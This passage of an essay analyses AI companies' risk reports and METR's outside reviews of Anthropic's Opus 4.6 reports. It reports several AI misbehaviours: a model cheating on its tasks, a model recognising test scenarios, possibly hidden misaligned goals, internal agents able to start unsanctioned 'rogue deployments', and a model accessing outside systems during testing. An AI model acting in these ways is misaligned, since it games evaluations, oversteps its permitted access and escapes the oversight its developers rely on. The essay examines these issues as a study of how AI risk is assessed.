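Waiting would have left the report further out of date, since by publication day Anthropic had released two newer models that the report did not cover, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Negotiating a common text might also have led Anthropic to soften its conclusion or METR to soften its objections. Instead, each group took responsibility for its own text, as Carlsmith and his reviewers had done, and this time the reviewers had seen confidential evidence.

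The drawback is that readers have to work out for themselves who is right. The team's announcement does not identify which criticisms the authors rejected as mistaken and which they had no time to address.

The authors stated in advance what would cast doubt on their conclusion, which nobody had done for the Iraq estimate. The list included a new model whose reasoning was at least three months of progress ahead of Opus 4's, and the use of a model where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. They applied these conditions to Anthropic's newer models and found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

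### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to writing similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. Its report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, shortly after the model's release. METR received the report on February 11, sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25 and received a revised report on March 3. METR then published a separate review of each version.

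Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop 2 of its 8 significant objections and 6 of its 15 minor ones. METR (2026) still advised readers to use its review of the first version, because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. If METR had published only the later review, readers would have credited Anthropic with corrections that an outsider had prompted.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made two major objections. It objected that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might have missed problems, because the model could recognise artificial scenarios and because other testing had found misconduct that the company's assessment had not caught. METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not checked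 the two models in exactly the same way. It also objected that Anthropic offered very little evidence of what the model could not do.

Anthropic based its case on four main claims, one of which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but marked its position on that claim as "uncertain" in both reviews. It explained that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. It was reasonable to consider this evidence in March, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model.

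Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and METR withdrew or downgraded several objections because of answers that the public cannot read. METR labelled these cases, so readers know where they are relying on its word. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to complete a hidden task had methodological flaws and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

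Anthropic also had the right to veto the publication of METR's reviews. It did not use the veto, and it prompted only one change, to a minor point about how it had trained the model. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

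### Sixteen colleagues and a survey

Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 covered several dangers, including the possibility that AI could automate scientific research. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so it based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to the report, none of them believed it met this threshold.

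Five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely that the model would reach that level, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The company disclosed the original answers in its system card, a separate document about the model's testing, but someone who read only that sentence in the risk report would have thought the answers were unanimous.

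METR found that one of the five people reported to have given a new answer in Anthropic's survey had never directly given it. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It had other doubts about the survey.

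The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so 16 people who each believed the chance was 45 percent would have produced the same result as 16 who believed it was 1 percent. The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Respondents were told in the introduction that the company would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of AI tools had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

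Contacting only the people who gave alarming answers can bias a result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe the model could do the job, the other 12 doubt it, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. Then 3 believers and 3 sceptics tick "likely", while the fourth believer ticks "unlikely". If the company rechecks only the 6 "likely" answers, it corrects the sceptics' mistakes and reports 3 believers. That is closer to the true figure of 4 than the original 6 was, but the company would have had to recheck everyone to find the fourth believer.

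METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations involved strong pressure, though it had seen only summaries. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1 percent or a free choice of percentage.

METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could also speed up progress dangerously. Anthropic had also assumed, without giving a reason, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields such as biological weapons research.

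METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it did not think Anthropic's evidence was adequate to show this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. An executive who hears only that METR agreed would not learn that it found the company's evidence inadequate.

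### METR as the author

In its reviews, METR commented on a case that Anthropic had written. In May 2026 it published its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

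The subject was "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months. "Plausibly" is vague in the same way as "very low", since readers cannot tell what probability METR had in mind.

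The companies had no right to approve the public text, which gave METR more independence than before. METR was also unusually frank about the limits of that independence:

- Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
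- METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR said that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this had influenced the project's design and individual decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the summary described the problem well, saying that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs to be evaluated.

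Assessors rarely disclose that they have softened a text, as this one did. The disclosure suggests that the softening affected details and comparisons more than the main finding, which was unflattering. The effect of letting companies withdraw silently is harder to dismiss, because readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

### A higher rating without an outside review

Anthropic published its next company-wide report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most coverage treated this change as the main news, though METR had used both phrases in its review of the 2025 pilot for what seems to have been the same conclusion.

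Anthropic also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who assessed the company's safeguards then and assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong, and a second assessor who assumed the same would not have caught the error.

The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, can request an external review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one in August, and says it should at least do so next time. Speed is a weak reason to skip a review, because METR's two reviews earlier in the year came out after the reports they covered and did not delay them. Without a review, readers cannot tell whether an outsider would have accepted the August report's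 "low" rating, or accepted it only for different reasons, as METR did with automated research.

### OpenAI's advisers and safety cases

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders from several departments, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group.

The case for that change is that executives have commercial reasons to release a model, and an adviser they can ignore may not restrain them. But a group with a veto would become the decision-maker and face the same commercial pressure. Its members are already company leaders, so the veto might not make OpenAI's decisions much more independent. A narrower reform would let leadership keep the power to overrule the group but require it to publish each such decision with its reasons. Similarly, the director who issued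 US intelligence estimates could overrule the agencies, but the agencies could record their objections in the text.

OpenAI has also been changing its rules. In May 2026, it described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and published a second framework to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that by August the company had admitted its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting them, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing.

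*Managing frontier AI risk*, the November 2026 document that set out OpenAI's staged reviews, also introduced safety cases. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that a model is safe enough instead of waiting for someone to show that it is dangerous. If critics have access to this structured argument, they can also challenge it step by step, as Carlsmith's reviewers did with his. The separate review for internal use matters because METR's May report had found problems with agents that companies were running internally, whether or not the public could use them.

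The term "safety case" may overstate the rigor of AI companies' risk assessments. Bowman's team called its document a "risk report" instead because, in other industries, a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. OpenAI has made a similar concession about its own safety cases.

Outsiders have learned of disagreement inside OpenAI mostly from sources other than its safety documents. The chair of the board's safety committee described in court the committee's requests for delay, journalists reported that researchers' concerns had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and some staff spoke out when they resigned. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing, but outside testers do not necessarily see the company's argument for releasing a model or learn which employees rejected that argument.

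### What staff say in their own names

Three personal statements from autumn 2026 sound much more alarming than the companies' reports, but they contradict the reports less than they seem to.

Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot and now Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk, which agrees with Anthropic's official rating. That rating covers Anthropic's existing models, while his extinction estimate covers whatever any developer may build over the next ten years.

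The two views are consistent only if the risk grows. A 10 percent risk of human extinction spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, which few people would call "low." Hubinger presumably expects most of the risk to come from later models, and if that is right, the ratings in Anthropic's future reports should rise. Someone who read only the August report would learn that the risk is low, but not that a senior researcher at the company expects it to become much higher.

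The same newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His criticism of the companies' conduct conflicts with their assurances that their procedures are adequate. It is compatible with a low risk from today's models, since a company can behave recklessly for years before it builds something that can do great harm.

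David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Of the three statements, Robinson's bears most directly on whether readers can trust the published assessments, because he knew how staff had written them. But the word "broken" is too general to show that a report contained a false sentence or left out a test result. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and hold back a model that autumn support its reply, although the training pauses followed incidents that its controls had failed to prevent.

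The dissenters on the JNC 8 blood pressure panel named the recommendation they rejected and explained why, so other doctors could check their argument. A general warning gives outsiders much less to check. Current employees may be reluctant to say more in public, and former employees may be unable to disclose confidential evidence. If the risk report printed a dissenter's personal estimate as a minority statement, readers could compare it directly with the official rating.

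### Who decides, and on which text

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. The stress-testing team and METR can criticise the report but not block it. Anthropic makes the unredacted text available to its technical staff as well as the stress-testing team, so quite a few employees can object, and it publishes a redacted version. METR thought the redactions in the two sabotage reports were reasonable overall and had little influence on its conclusions about Opus 4.6.

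Timing does more than secrecy to separate the decision from the criticism. The table shows when each report and review appeared. The objection counts come from METR's own lists, and none of its final versions contains a critical objection.

| Anthropic report | Published | METR's review published | Significant objections, first and final version | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
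| Pilot on Opus 4 | October 2025, five months after the model's release | October 2025 | 6, then 3 | Agreed |
| Sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 | February 2026, shortly after release | March 2026 | 8, then 6 | Agreed |
| Automated research, in the February report | February 2026 | May 2026 | 5, then 4 | Agreed, but not on Anthropic's evidence |
| Company-wide report | August 2026 | The trust did not request one | None | None |

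In all of these cases, the executives released the model without METR's finished review. By the time METR's review of the automated-research section came out in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered. A late review can still improve the next report, as METR's questions about training did. It can also stop a company from repeating a weak argument, such as one that relies on a survey of 16 colleagues in which the lowest answer option covered any probability from 0 to 50 percent.

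A review that comes after the decision a risk report was supposed to inform cannot change that decision. OpenAI's staged reviews come before each decision, so an objection raised there could still stop a release, but only if the decision-makers get to read it.
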